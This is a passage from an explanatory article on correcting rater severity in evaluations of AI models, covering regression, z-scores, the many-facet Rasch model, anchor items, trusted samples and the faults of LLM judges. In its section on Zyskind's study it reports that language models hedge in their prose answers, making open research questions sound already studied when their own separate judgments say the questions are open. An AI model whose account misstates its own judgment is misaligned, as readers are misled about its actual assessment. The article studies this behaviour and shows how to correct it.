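When the assignment is already unbalanced, the organiser can try to remove each rater's severity afterwards:

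adjusted score = score − rater's average + panel's average

This works well if all the raters scored the same replies, or random selections from the same pool. It works less well for X and Y, because the experts graded more of the better model's replies. Treating each group as a single rater, and assuming equal numbers of replies from X and Y, the averages are:

| | X's replies | Y's replies | Everything the group graded |
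|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.52 |
| Others | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.08 |

After the subtraction, X averages 2.93 and Y 2.67. The order is right again, but the gap is 0.26 instead of 0.4. The experts' average of 2.52 reflects both their severity and the quality of X's replies, so subtracting it removes some of X's real advantage. If experts had graded all of X's replies and none of Y's, the two models would have had identical averages, whatever their quality.

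A regression avoids this problem as long as each group has graded some of both models' replies:

score = model term + rater term + error

It compares X and Y within each row of the table, where the gap is 0.4 both times.

Many evaluations of machine translation use z-scores, which also divide by the standard deviation of the rater's scores. This helps if one rater uses the whole scale and another uses only the middle. But it assumes that each rater saw an equally varied set of items. If all the items a rater saw really were mediocre, z-scores would exaggerate the small differences between them.

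Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, checked whether z-scores remove only differences between raters. WMT is an annual machine translation competition that used z-scores for its official rankings. Knowles recalculated the rankings without the scores for human translations, which shouldn't have changed the order of the machine systems if z-scores corrected only for raters. The order changed in 4 of 21 language pairs when raters had scored separate sentences, with nearly every system in each rater's batch, and in 18 of 25 when raters had scored whole documents, with only some systems in each batch. Many of these changes were swaps between close competitors, but they show that a system's z-score depended partly on which other systems were in the same batch.

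Choosing between raw scores and z-scores can change which system ranks first. In the multimodal test in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), one system came first on raw scores and another on z-scores.

Riley and colleagues only weakly recommend z-scores. In their simulations, z-scores helped modestly when the assignment was balanced and more when it wasn't.

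### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model estimates quality, difficulty and severity together, and its "facets" are these influences on a score. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide by Eckes, gives an equation that can be written in words as:

ln(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = quality − difficulty − severity − thresholdₖ

- Pₖ is the probability that this rater gives this reply a score of k on this criterion, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next lower score. Their ratio is the odds of the higher score, and ln is the natural logarithm.
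- Quality belongs to the reply, difficulty to the criterion and severity to the rater, as in the formula for a single score, but none of them is in points any more.
- Thresholdₖ is how hard it is to move from k − 1 to k. Each step has its own threshold, so moving from 4 to 5 can be harder than moving from 1 to 2.

All these quantities are measured in logits, where a logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of one score rather than the next lower one. If a rater is one logit more severe than another, their odds of giving the higher score are the other rater's odds divided by 2.72.

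A pass-or-fail criterion has only one threshold, which the analyst can set to zero. The equation then becomes:

probability of a pass = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(quality − difficulty − severity))

Suppose a reply has a quality of 1.0 and the criterion has a difficulty of 0. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, quality minus difficulty minus severity is 1.0 − 0 − (−0.5) = 1.5 logits, so the rater passes the reply with a probability of about 0.82. A severe rater with a severity of +0.5 passes it with a probability of about 0.62, because the result is only 0.5 logits.

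An analyst uses the same calculation in reverse. The severe rater's 62% pass rate on a set of similar replies corresponds to 0.5 logits, and adding back the rater's severity of 0.5 gives a quality of 1.0. The lenient rater's 82% corresponds to 1.5 logits, and subtracting 0.5 also gives 1.0. In practice nobody knows the severities in advance, so software estimates quality, difficulty and severity together by finding the values that best account for all the scores.

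The Rasch model corrects scores near the ends of the scale better than subtraction does. The same two raters have a 99% and a 97% chance of passing an excellent reply with a quality of 4.0. Their severities still differ by one logit, but the gap in their pass rates is 2 percentage points, compared with 20 for the weaker reply. Subtracting a fixed amount from one rater's pass rate would correct too much for this reply or too little for the weaker one.

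In an analysis in the Council of Europe guide, 18 trained raters marked essays by learners of German on a four-level scale. Two raters had nearly the same average score, 3.48 and 3.45, so subtracting averages would have treated them as about equally severe. But one had marked weaker essays than the other. Adjusting for the quality of the essays changed their averages to 3.94 and 3.15, about 0.8 levels apart.

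### Checking that the model fits

The estimates are meaningful only if the raters behave roughly as the equation assumes. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which uses the Rasch model to audit LLM judges, follows the tradition of requiring the data to fit the model rather than changing the model to fit the data.

The usual check compares each score with the one the model predicts. If the predicted score for a reply is 3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and Dan gives it a 1, his score is 2.75 standard deviations below the prediction, because (1 − 3.2) ÷ 0.8 = −2.75. The analyst squares these deviations and averages them for each rater. The plain average, called outfit, is sensitive to a few very surprising scores. Infit is a weighted average that gives more weight to items whose scores were hard to predict, so it detects a rater who is often somewhat erratic.

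Both statistics should be close to 1. Researchers commonly accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, though some prefer 0.7 to 1.3 when the stakes are high. A high value suggests that a rater is inconsistent, while a low one means the scores are too predictable, perhaps because the rater gives nearly everything a 3 or copies a colleague.

Raters can fit the model well and still disagree. All 18 essay raters had an infit between 0.75 and 1.39, which means each applied a fairly steady standard, but those standards were very different, with the harshest and most lenient raters 4.64 logits apart.

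A panel can also pass these checks when the criteria don't belong on one scale. In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues applied the Rasch model to safety ratings of 100 chatbot conversations. Five raters judged each conversation on six questions, including whether it was harmful, biased or misleading. The raters' severities ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits, and their infit was good. But the pattern of the remaining errors suggested that the six questions measured several things. A single adjusted "safety" score would then mix them, however well it corrected for severity.

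Because a high score on these questions meant more harm, the most "severe" of the five raters was the one who reported the least.

### Adding familiarity to the model

The basic equation gives each rater one severity for all criteria. That is a poor fit for familiar raters if their knowledge matters for accuracy but not for tone. An analyst can add a term for each combination of group and criterion:

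ln(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = quality − difficulty − severity − group's extra severity on this criterion − thresholdₖ

Suppose familiar raters are 0.9 logits more severe than others about accuracy and 0.1 more severe about tone. The basic equation would assign them a severity difference of about 0.5 on both, correcting their accuracy scores by 0.4 logits too little and their tone scores by 0.4 too much. The extra term allows the severity difference to vary by criterion.

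Niu and colleagues describe a simpler check, which compares the total score raters gave on a criterion with the total the model predicts. A difference of two or more standard errors is worth investigating. If each group has several raters, an analyst can run the check separately for familiar and unfamiliar raters.

Finding such a difference doesn't justify removing it. The familiar raters may be more severe about accuracy because they know which claims are false.

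### Raters must share items

The Rasch model can separate raters' severity from the quality of the items only if the raters are linked by items they have scored in common. If Asha and Ben score one set of replies and Carla and Dan score a different set, a low average from the first pair could mean harsh raters or bad replies.

JALT, the Japan Association for Language Teaching, describes a speech contest in which organisers divided 51 students among three rooms, each with its own panel of three judges, and gave prizes to the three highest scores overall. If one room's judges were harsh, its best speaker could have missed a prize, and nobody could tell this from the scores. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* explains that estimates from separate groups like these aren't directly comparable.

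If nobody notices the missing links until scoring is over, the analyst has to make an assumption. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* suggests treating the groups as equally able on average if organisers assigned people to judges at random. That assumption is reasonable for large groups but risky for small ones. If students' abilities have a standard deviation of one logit, the true averages of two randomly assigned groups of 17 will typically differ by about 0.34 logits by chance.

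A chain of shared items is enough, in principle, to compare raters. If Asha and Ben score some of the same replies, Ben and Carla share others, and Carla and Dan share others, all four are linked. But a comparison between Asha and Dan then includes the errors from every step of the chain, so it's safer to have everyone score the same small set of replies.

Correcting for differences between raters needn't take many extra ratings. Riley and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of ratings, scoring many documents once gave more stable rankings than scoring half as many twice. An organiser can therefore have the whole panel score perhaps 20 replies and one person score each of the rest. They studied experienced professionals, though, and inconsistent raters may need to score more replies in common.

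### Adjusted ratings of AI summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied these methods to a comparison of AI models by reanalysing data from a 2020 OpenAI study, in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles. The data contain 6,312 ratings covering 639 articles and 19 sources of summaries. Most of the sources were language models trained in different ways, and the others included human writers and a method that copied an article's first three sentences. Raters gave each summary a score from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality.

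Agreement was modest, with quadratic weighted kappa ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy on summaries rated by at least two people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a version of the Rasch model with separate thresholds for each rater to detect raters who avoid the ends of the scale. In their plot of estimated severities, most raters were near 0 logits, but three were consistently lenient and three others mostly severe. One of the severe raters also stayed close to the middle of the scale.

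Before adjustment, T5 had the highest average score among the AI models, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback, meaning people's choices between pairs of summaries. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that lenient raters had raised some models' scores and harsh raters had lowered others.

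Severity may not explain the whole change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so a harsh rater should have lowered every model's scores by a similar amount. Part of the change also appeared in a simpler statistical model with no severity terms, which had already moved one of the human-feedback models from third place to second.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate Rasch model to each source, because they couldn't estimate one that included all 19. Separate models don't automatically share a zero point, so two equally good summaries can get different values from different models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe no step that would align the 19 scales, so some of the new ranking may reflect differences in zero points rather than in the quality of the summaries.

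Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, which seems right. Their study shows that the choice of correction can change which AI model ranks first. It doesn't show that the adjusted ranking is the true one, because nobody checked it against an independent standard.

### A shift that every rater shares

None of the methods described so far can detect an error that all the raters share. Suppose two raters with severities of 0 and 1.0 score a reply with a quality of 1.0. Subtracting severity from quality gives totals of 1.0 and 0 logits. Severities of −0.5 and 0.5 and a quality of 0.5 give the same totals, so it's impossible to tell from the scores which description is true. Software sets the average severity to zero, so any harshness that the whole panel shares is counted as low quality.

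So if everyone on a panel has read the same papers about sycophancy, and this shifts all their scores in the same way, the shift stays in the results. This does little harm if the organiser only wants to know which of two chatbots is more sycophantic and the shift affects both equally. But it matters if the organiser wants to claim that a chatbot averages below 2, or to compare this year's scores with those from last year's panel, which was less familiar with sycophancy.

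Anchor items make the shift visible. If a set of replies has a known average of 2.0 and the panel gives it 2.5, the panel is scoring 0.5 points too high on replies of that kind. The organiser can also correct each rater separately:

corrected score = score − (rater's average on the anchors − anchors' correct average)

Slator's *Meta Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* describes a similar procedure for translations. Every evaluator scores the ordinary items and a fixed set that covers a wide range of quality. The range matters because a rater may be accurate about poor replies but too generous about good ones, and a single correction would then be wrong for both.

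A handful of anchors gives only a rough correction. If a rater's individual scores vary by about one point for reasons other than severity, an estimate of their severity from ten anchors has a standard error of 0.32 points. With twenty-five anchors, the standard error falls to 0.2. If a rater is only 0.1 points too harsh, a correction based on ten anchors would usually add more error than it removed.

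Raters can also become harsher or more lenient as they work (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026). The usual Rasch models assume that a rater's severity stays constant throughout (*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, 2026). The organiser can check for such changes by spreading the anchors through the exercise instead of putting them all at the start.

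Anchors also become outdated. In the audio study of machine translation, raters put a human translation last in both tests, although the researchers say it should ideally have come first. The raters may have been partly right, because *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machine translations now surpass the human reference on measures of accuracy. The same ranking might once have been good evidence that the raters were wrong. An anchor needs a correct score that somebody can defend from its content, not just from its author's reputation.

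### When experts are lower because they are right

Making every rater's average equal assumes that the differences between averages are errors. Suppose half the medical replies in a set are sound and deserve a 4, while the other half contain a subtle mistake and deserve a 2. Only experts notice the mistakes.

| | Sound replies | Faulty replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, before correction | 4 | 2 | 3 |
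| Others, before correction | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Experts, after correction | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Others, after correction | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The correction replaces the experts' scores, which were all right, with wrong ones. With a pass mark of 2.5, the faulty replies now pass even on the experts' scores.

The two groups agree about the sound replies and disagree only about the faulty ones. This pattern is a warning sign, and the overall averages of 3 and 4 hide it.

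Riley and colleagues note that equalising raters' averages makes sense only if the organiser trusts all raters equally. They also tried giving more weight to raters who mark more errors, on the theory that professional translators seldom invent errors but often overlook them. This did little to make rankings more stable, but that isn't a fair test of the theory, because a method can make scores more accurate without making rankings more stable.

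Assuming that experts are always right is no safer. Li found that grant reviewers who knew an applicant's area were better informed but also biased. Removing the entire difference between experts' scores and other raters' scores therefore discards the experts' information along with their bias, while leaving the scores uncorrected keeps both. Anchor items can help separate the information from the bias.

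### Calibrating against a small trusted set

Anchors are chosen to cover the scale. A trusted set is instead a random sample of the replies being evaluated, which a few carefully selected people score with more time and checking than the main panel can afford. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining the two sources. Statisticians developed it to correct large numbers of AI predictions, but it works for any cheap score:

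estimate = panel's average on all replies + (trusted average − panel's average on the trusted sample)

Suppose a panel gives 1,000 replies an average score of 3.1. Trusted raters also score a random 100 of those replies and give them an average of 2.6, while the panel's average for the same 100 is 3.0. The panel's scores are therefore about 0.4 too high, and the corrected estimate for all 1,000 replies is 3.1 − 0.4 = 2.7.

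The organiser could ignore the panel and use the trusted average of 2.6, which has a standard error of 0.10 if trusted scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The combined estimate is more precise if the panel makes similar errors on most replies. If the panel's scores also have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the differences between trusted and panel scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error falls to about 0.07. The organiser would need about twice as many trusted scores to reach that without the panel.

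If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, however, the standard error is about 0.12, and using the panel's scores makes the estimate worse. Some versions of the method avoid this by giving the panel's scores less weight when they predict the trusted scores poorly.

The trusted sample has to be random, or the correction may not apply to the other replies. A comparison of two AI models, X and Y, also needs a sample from each. If X's confident tone impresses the panel, a correction based on Y's replies will leave X's scores too high.

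The method moves the panel's average to where the trusted raters would have put it, so the corrected average can't be more accurate than their scores. If Asha and Ben score the trusted set, and both learned from ELEPHANT to count sympathy as sycophancy, the correction applies their mistake to all 1,000 replies without increasing the standard error.

Careful selection and training don't guarantee good labels. In *All that Glitters*, Hardy (2025) examined ratings of mathematics lessons by 63 people recruited for their mathematical background. The raters had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to keep their standards aligned. Yet the correlation between two raters' scores for the same lessons ranged from only 0.19 to 0.47 across 13 criteria. An organiser who treated one such rater's scores as the truth would mostly be copying that person's errors and preferences.

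Eckes notes that trusted scores usually come from a consensus among experts. Since a confident expert can sway the others, it's better to have people with different backgrounds score the trusted set separately first, and to keep those scores. If they still can't agree after discussion, the set has no single correct answer to calibrate against.

### Reporting panels separately

Sometimes two groups disagree because they are judging different things, and a correction would hide this. Suppose experts and ordinary users score the quality of two chatbots' health advice.

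| | Experts | Users | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot V | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Chatbot W | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

Experts prefer W and users prefer V. W wins whenever the experts' scores have more than a third of the weight, and V wins otherwise. That weight depends on whether the organiser cares more about sound advice or satisfied users, so no statistical method can choose it.

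Averages can also hide disagreement within a group. An average of 3 might mean that everyone gave a reply a 3, or that half gave it a 1 and half a 5. In a safety test, the second case is much more worrying because half the raters saw a serious problem. Niu and colleagues point out that raters in their safety data may have disagreed for legitimate reasons, such as different ideas of what counts as harm. Recording every score and who gave it lets later analysts examine these disagreements.

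Decisions often need one number rather than a distribution of scores, such as when a company is deciding whether to release a model or a buyer is choosing between V and W. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* says that a single score per system allows direct comparison, but that compressing several qualities into one number favours some of them over others.

That is a good reason to calculate a combined score, but not to publish it alone. The organiser can set the weights before seeing the results, report each panel's scores alongside the total, and state how far the weights would have to change to reverse the decision. If V won at every weight, the disagreement between experts and users wouldn't affect the choice. In the example it does, and readers can't tell this from the combined scores of 3.0 and 3.1 alone.

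### Choosing a correction

An organiser should correct only the differences that there is good reason to consider errors, and use the simplest method that removes them.

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| Scoring hasn't started | Give each rater all the models' replies to the same questions, and have everyone score a small common set that includes anchors |
| Assignment was balanced and only the ranking matters | Compare the raw averages |
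| Assignment was unbalanced but raters share items | Use a regression with a term for each rater |
| The same, with several criteria or many scores near the ends of the scale | Use the many-facet Rasch model, and check its fit |
| Groups of raters share no items | Have them all score a common set before correcting anything |
| The level of the scores matters, or every rater is familiar with the subject | Correct with anchors or a random trusted sample |
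| Familiar and unfamiliar raters disagree only about certain replies or criteria | Leave their averages alone and use anchors to find out who is right |
| The groups represent different purposes, such as safety and user satisfaction | Report them separately, and fix the weights in advance if the decision needs one number |

If two defensible corrections put the AI models in a different order, the organiser should report both and treat the ranking as unsettled.

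## When the rater is a language model

An LLM judge can be familiar with a subject from its training data, which may even include the graded item, or from its prompt, which may include a rubric, scored examples or related papers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) points out that models rely on patterns from their training data unless the prompt adds information.

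A language model's familiarity with a subject can come from its training or from its prompt, much as Asha's can come from the papers she read last year or the briefing she got this morning. An organiser can read and edit the whole prompt but can't remove what the model learned in training. Asking the model what it has read is also less reliable than asking Asha.

### How a closely related paper changes the answer

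In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) examined both kinds of familiarity. Zyskind asked six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied a particular research question. Each model answered in prose and, in a separate session, with a forced yes or no. Two other models sorted the prose answers into "studied", "open" and "hedged". An answer counted as hedged if it described the question as partly studied, described it as open but mostly covered by earlier work, or left its status unclear.

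Six models were tested on 40 questions from conference papers that appeared after their training. When it had to choose, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its prose answers. For the other five models, the gap between these two rates was 30 to 62 percentage points.

To find out what caused the hedging, Zyskind took 40 questions that published papers had answered and changed one or two core parts of each, such as the method or setting, so that searches found no paper answering the new version. The models received four related papers per question, including the one that had answered the original. Zyskind then replaced that paper with one that only shared the topic.

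| | Closest paper supplied | Topical paper instead |
|---|---|---|
| Prose answers that hedged | 61% | 33% |
| Separate judgments that correctly said "open" | 97% | 91% |

The closest paper made the prose less clear, but if anything it made the judgments slightly more accurate.

Replacing the paper reduced hedging by 47 points when the model couldn't name it from memory, but by only 14 points when it could. Zyskind tested this by asking each model, without supplying any papers, which work answered the original question. The comparison is observational, and Anthropic's models could name most of the papers, so other differences between the two companies' models may explain part of the gap. Still, deleting a fact from the prompt doesn't guarantee that it will stop influencing a judge.

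On the questions from new conference papers, the models claimed 43 times that a cited paper answered the question or missed only one core part of it, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the models checked the same papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. Some hedging is reasonable when a question differs from a published one in a single respect, because a researcher should hear that much of the work exists.

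### Faults of reporting and faults of judgment

Zyskind's correction uses the model's separate answers instead of its prose:

1. The model gives its yes-or-no judgment.
2. It checks each cited paper against the question, one at a time.
3. A fixed template states the judgment, explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered and lists the other papers as related work.

No model writes the final text, so the judgment reaches the reader unchanged. Astra's share of plain "open" answers on the conference questions rose from 8% to 95%. When all six models received the same papers, the share rose from 52% to 92%. Asking the models to state their judgment first and then continue in prose raised it only to 63%, because the description of earlier work that followed still made the question sound partly answered.

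The size of the improvement is unsurprising, since the template only repeats the judgment, and 92% of the judgments were right. The correction shows that most of the fault on these questions came from how the judgments were reported. It can't repair a wrong judgment. Anthropic's Fable wrongly judged 18% of the conference questions to be already studied, and its corrected answers state those mistakes with no hedge to warn the reader.

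Rubric scores can also lose information that a model's probability estimates contain. Zyskind compared 40 studied questions with their open variants, leaving out the papers that answered the studied ones. The models rated a studied question as more likely to have been studied before than an open one about 84% of the time. Their novelty grades on a five-point scale put the two in the right order only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. An open question can be a small step beyond earlier work, so the two measures needn't match exactly, but the grades barely separated the questions.

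Memory helped the models with these judgments, much as background knowledge helps a specialist reviewer. When the prompt omitted the paper that answered a question, Astra correctly said "studied" 92% of the time if it could name the paper and 21% of the time if it couldn't.

The lesson for someone grading chatbot replies is to ask the judge direct questions. A judge might describe the draft of the team lead's complaint as "supportive, if a little one-sided" and give it a 2 for sycophancy, yet say yes when asked separately whether the draft treats the sabotage as a fact. Zyskind didn't test sycophancy, so an organiser would need to try both approaches on replies with known scores.

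### Judges that recognise the item

A model may agree with human experts partly because it has already seen the work they judged. Zyskind tested this on research ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. The conference's reviewers had graded their novelty from 1 to 5. The models had to name a work that addressed each idea, without papers or a search tool. Zyskind counted an idea as recognised if the work named was from the submission year or later and wasn't among the idea's references.

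The models recognised 72% of the ideas that reviewers had graded most novel and 33% of those graded least novel, perhaps because the more novel papers became better known. A system trained to predict the reviewers' grades could therefore rely on whether it recognises an idea, without assessing novelty.

Recognizing a paper can also lead a model to the wrong judgment. In their prose answers, the models said that 58% of the most novel ideas had already been studied, compared with 28% of the least novel. Zyskind had told them to answer as of the original submission deadline, but a model that remembers the published paper may count it as earlier work.

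When the models graded novelty directly, they put a highly rated idea above a poorly rated one about 68% of the time, and the figure was nearly the same for recognised and unrecognised ideas. Recognition therefore doesn't seem to explain that result, although a sample of 150 ideas may be too small to show a moderate effect. The test for recognition also counts an idea as recognised when the model names the wrong later paper, and it can't detect whether a model has memorised the reviewers' grades.

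Models recognise more test items as they improve. Four older models recognised 13% of these ideas on average, while the six current ones recognised 55%. An organiser who checked a set of items for one model can't assume that the next model hasn't seen them.

In an audit of essay grading, Sunkavalli tested whether the models had memorised essays word for word. The models received the first 150 words of essays from two public collections and had to continue them. Their continuations were no closer to the real essays than tests on newly written essays would predict. This suggests that the models hadn't memorised the essays, but Sunkavalli calls the method a weak detector. A model could recognise an essay, or have learned how people scored similar ones, without being able to reproduce it.

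### Expected scores in the prompt

An organiser can accidentally reveal the desired result to an LLM judge. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models could infer intentions from movement. The models described short, silent animations of two triangles. In some animations, one triangle appears to coax or mock the other. Three LLM judges scored the descriptions, including a 0-to-5 score for how much intention each description attributed to the triangles.

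The team later found that the judges' prompt included an expected range of scores for each animation, based on the average for human participants. For the coaxing and mocking animations, the expected score was 4 or 5. The study compared the models with those same human averages, so the comparison was partly circular.

Zhang and colleagues had the same judges rescore the same descriptions without the expected ranges. The average score for intention on those animations fell from 2.46 to 2.31. The human average was 4.3, so the ranges had moved the scores less than a tenth of the way towards it. The main conclusion did not change either. The models' average was still closer to that of autistic adults on those animations, and to that of non-autistic adults on the other two kinds.

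That conclusion held partly because the expected ranges pushed scores up, while the team had found that models attribute too little intention. If the expected scores had been low, the same mistake would have exaggerated the finding. The team has no human scores for these descriptions, so nobody knows which set of scores was more accurate.

The judges still saw a summary of what happened in each animation because they needed it to tell whether a description was appropriate. Showing them the expected range wasn't justified, because it was a prediction of the score rather than a fact about the item.

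### Severity and halo in LLM judges

Eleven of the twelve LLM judges in Sunkavalli's audit scored lower on average than the human reference, by 23 to 189 points out of 1,000. That reference isn't a firm standard, because it came from websites that mark practice essays. In a second collection, in English, two trained people had scored every essay, and their averages differed by only about 1% of the scale, while those of the harshest and most generous LLM judges differed by 15% to 33%. A wider range is expected with eleven judges than with two, but even by standard deviation, which is a fairer comparison, the models' spread was 8 to 15 times that of the people.

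Calibration reduced these errors but did not make the judges accurate. With a pass mark of 600, one of the harshest models wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After Sunkavalli corrected the model's average score using 100 essays with human scores, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. Averaging repeated scores from the same model doesn't help much, because it makes the score steadier but leaves the model's bias in place.

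*Rating the Raters* had nine language models answer ten questions about each social media comment. All nine were more likely than the median human rater to describe a comment as hateful. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones were generally less likely to do so (a correlation of 0.52).

A single correction for each model wouldn't remove these differences, because they varied by question. The models applied the overall label "hate speech" especially readily, but were generally less ready than expected to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Examples suggest that they took these more serious terms literally. The differences also varied by the group under attack. All nine models judged comments about Muslims hateful more readily than expected, and they were generally less ready to judge comments about gay people hateful.

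LLM judges can also agree closely while using a scale badly. On the question about violence, the nine models had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, but the thresholds between the five answers were out of order, so the threshold for a stronger answer could be lower than the one before it. An organiser could not detect this from alpha, but could address it by merging some of the answers.

The evidence on halo, the tendency for a general impression to affect separate criteria, is less clear. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that LLM judges had at least as much halo as trained people, but it compared LLM scores on Portuguese essays with human scores on English ones. When the LLMs scored the same English essays on the same criteria, none showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because the estimates depend heavily on how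 the analyst sets up the model.

Scoring each criterion in a separate request can reduce halo either way. When Sunkavalli had six cheaper models do this instead of scoring all five criteria at once, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with reductions in five of the six models.

### When the judge changes version

A human rater may become stricter over several weeks, but an LLM judge's scoring can change overnight when its supplier replaces the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays.

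| Change of judge | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

Even successive versions of Claude Sonnet shifted scores in opposite directions, so an organiser can't predict the next change from the last. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability, the second would seem to write much worse. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average, but a single calibration could still be off by about 13 points in either direction.

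One of the twelve models became unavailable during the study, before it could grade the English essays. An organiser who plans to compare scores over several years should therefore keep the graded items as well as the scores, so that a replacement model can regrade them.

### Whether stronger models judge more like experts

Zyskind found that more capable models were better at judging whether someone had studied a question (a correlation of 0.65 across 22 models), but that they also had a larger gap between their judgments and their prose (0.81).

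There is little sign that stronger models share experts' preferences between research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for AI safety research. In each pair, an experienced researcher strongly preferred one proposal after discussing both with a colleague. Other researchers' scores implied the same preference about 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of pairs, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance despite leading on general tests of ability.

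Each model's margin of error is about 10 points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably. The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, so a model that disagreed with them wasn't necessarily wrong.

Part of the models' trouble came from their prompts. Each proposal answered a motivating question, and the models focused on how well it did so even though the rubric told judges not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. That is only about three pairs, but it suggests that leaving something out of a prompt works better than telling a judge to ignore it.

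### Checks before using an LLM judge

LLM judges on a panel can share the same errors even when they come from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a cheaper model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. On Jev's most confident mistakes, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. On rubrics with ordered scales, the judges also agreed more with one another than with the human scores. Some of those human scores were unreliable, but an organiser still can't treat agreement between models as confirmation from independent raters.

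It is also hard to guess which items a person should check. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate Rasch models to human and LLM scores for the SummEval news summaries, and counted a case as hard if the scores were far from what the Rasch model predicted. People and LLMs agreed moderately about which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37), but very little about which cases were hard (0.15). Hard cases for the LLMs more often involved a summary's faithfulness to its article, while hard cases for people more often involved its coherence. The LLMs were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, though leaving out the smallest didn't change the result.

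These findings suggest the following checks.

1. Decide whether a model should do the grading at all. Camuffo and colleagues advise against it for decisions such as hiring or clinical diagnosis, for subjects that need expertise beyond the model's training, and for concepts on which experts disagree for good reasons.

2. Read the complete prompt that the judge receives, including any text that software adds automatically. Remove anything that would be withheld from human raters, such as expected scores and model names. If something was left in by mistake, rescore the same items without it and report both results.

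3. Test whether the judge recognises the items. Ask it to identify their source without any supporting material, then compare its agreement with people on recognised and unrecognised items. Where possible, use items written after its training ended, and repeat the test for each new model.

4. Ask about each criterion in a separate request, and take the score from that answer instead of inferring it from a general comment. If the judge must also explain its score, check a sample of explanations for contradictions.

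5. Compare the judge with suitable human raters on 30 to 100 items of the kind it will grade. Look at average scores as well as correlations, and do this separately for each criterion and each AI system under evaluation. A judge can be accurate overall and still favour one system.

6. Reword the rubric and reverse the order of the criteria. Camuffo and colleagues found that small choices, such as the wording of the prompt or the model used, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. In the hate speech study, reversing the questions made four of the nine models clearly slower to call comments hateful. All four were among the less capable ones.

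7. Record the exact version of the judge and have it rescore a fixed set of items regularly. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the smallest change needed about 100. If the scores shift, calibrate the new version before combining its scores with the old ones.

8. Keep people involved after the judge passes. They should check a random sample that includes items on which several models agree, because checking only the models' disagreements would miss the errors they share.
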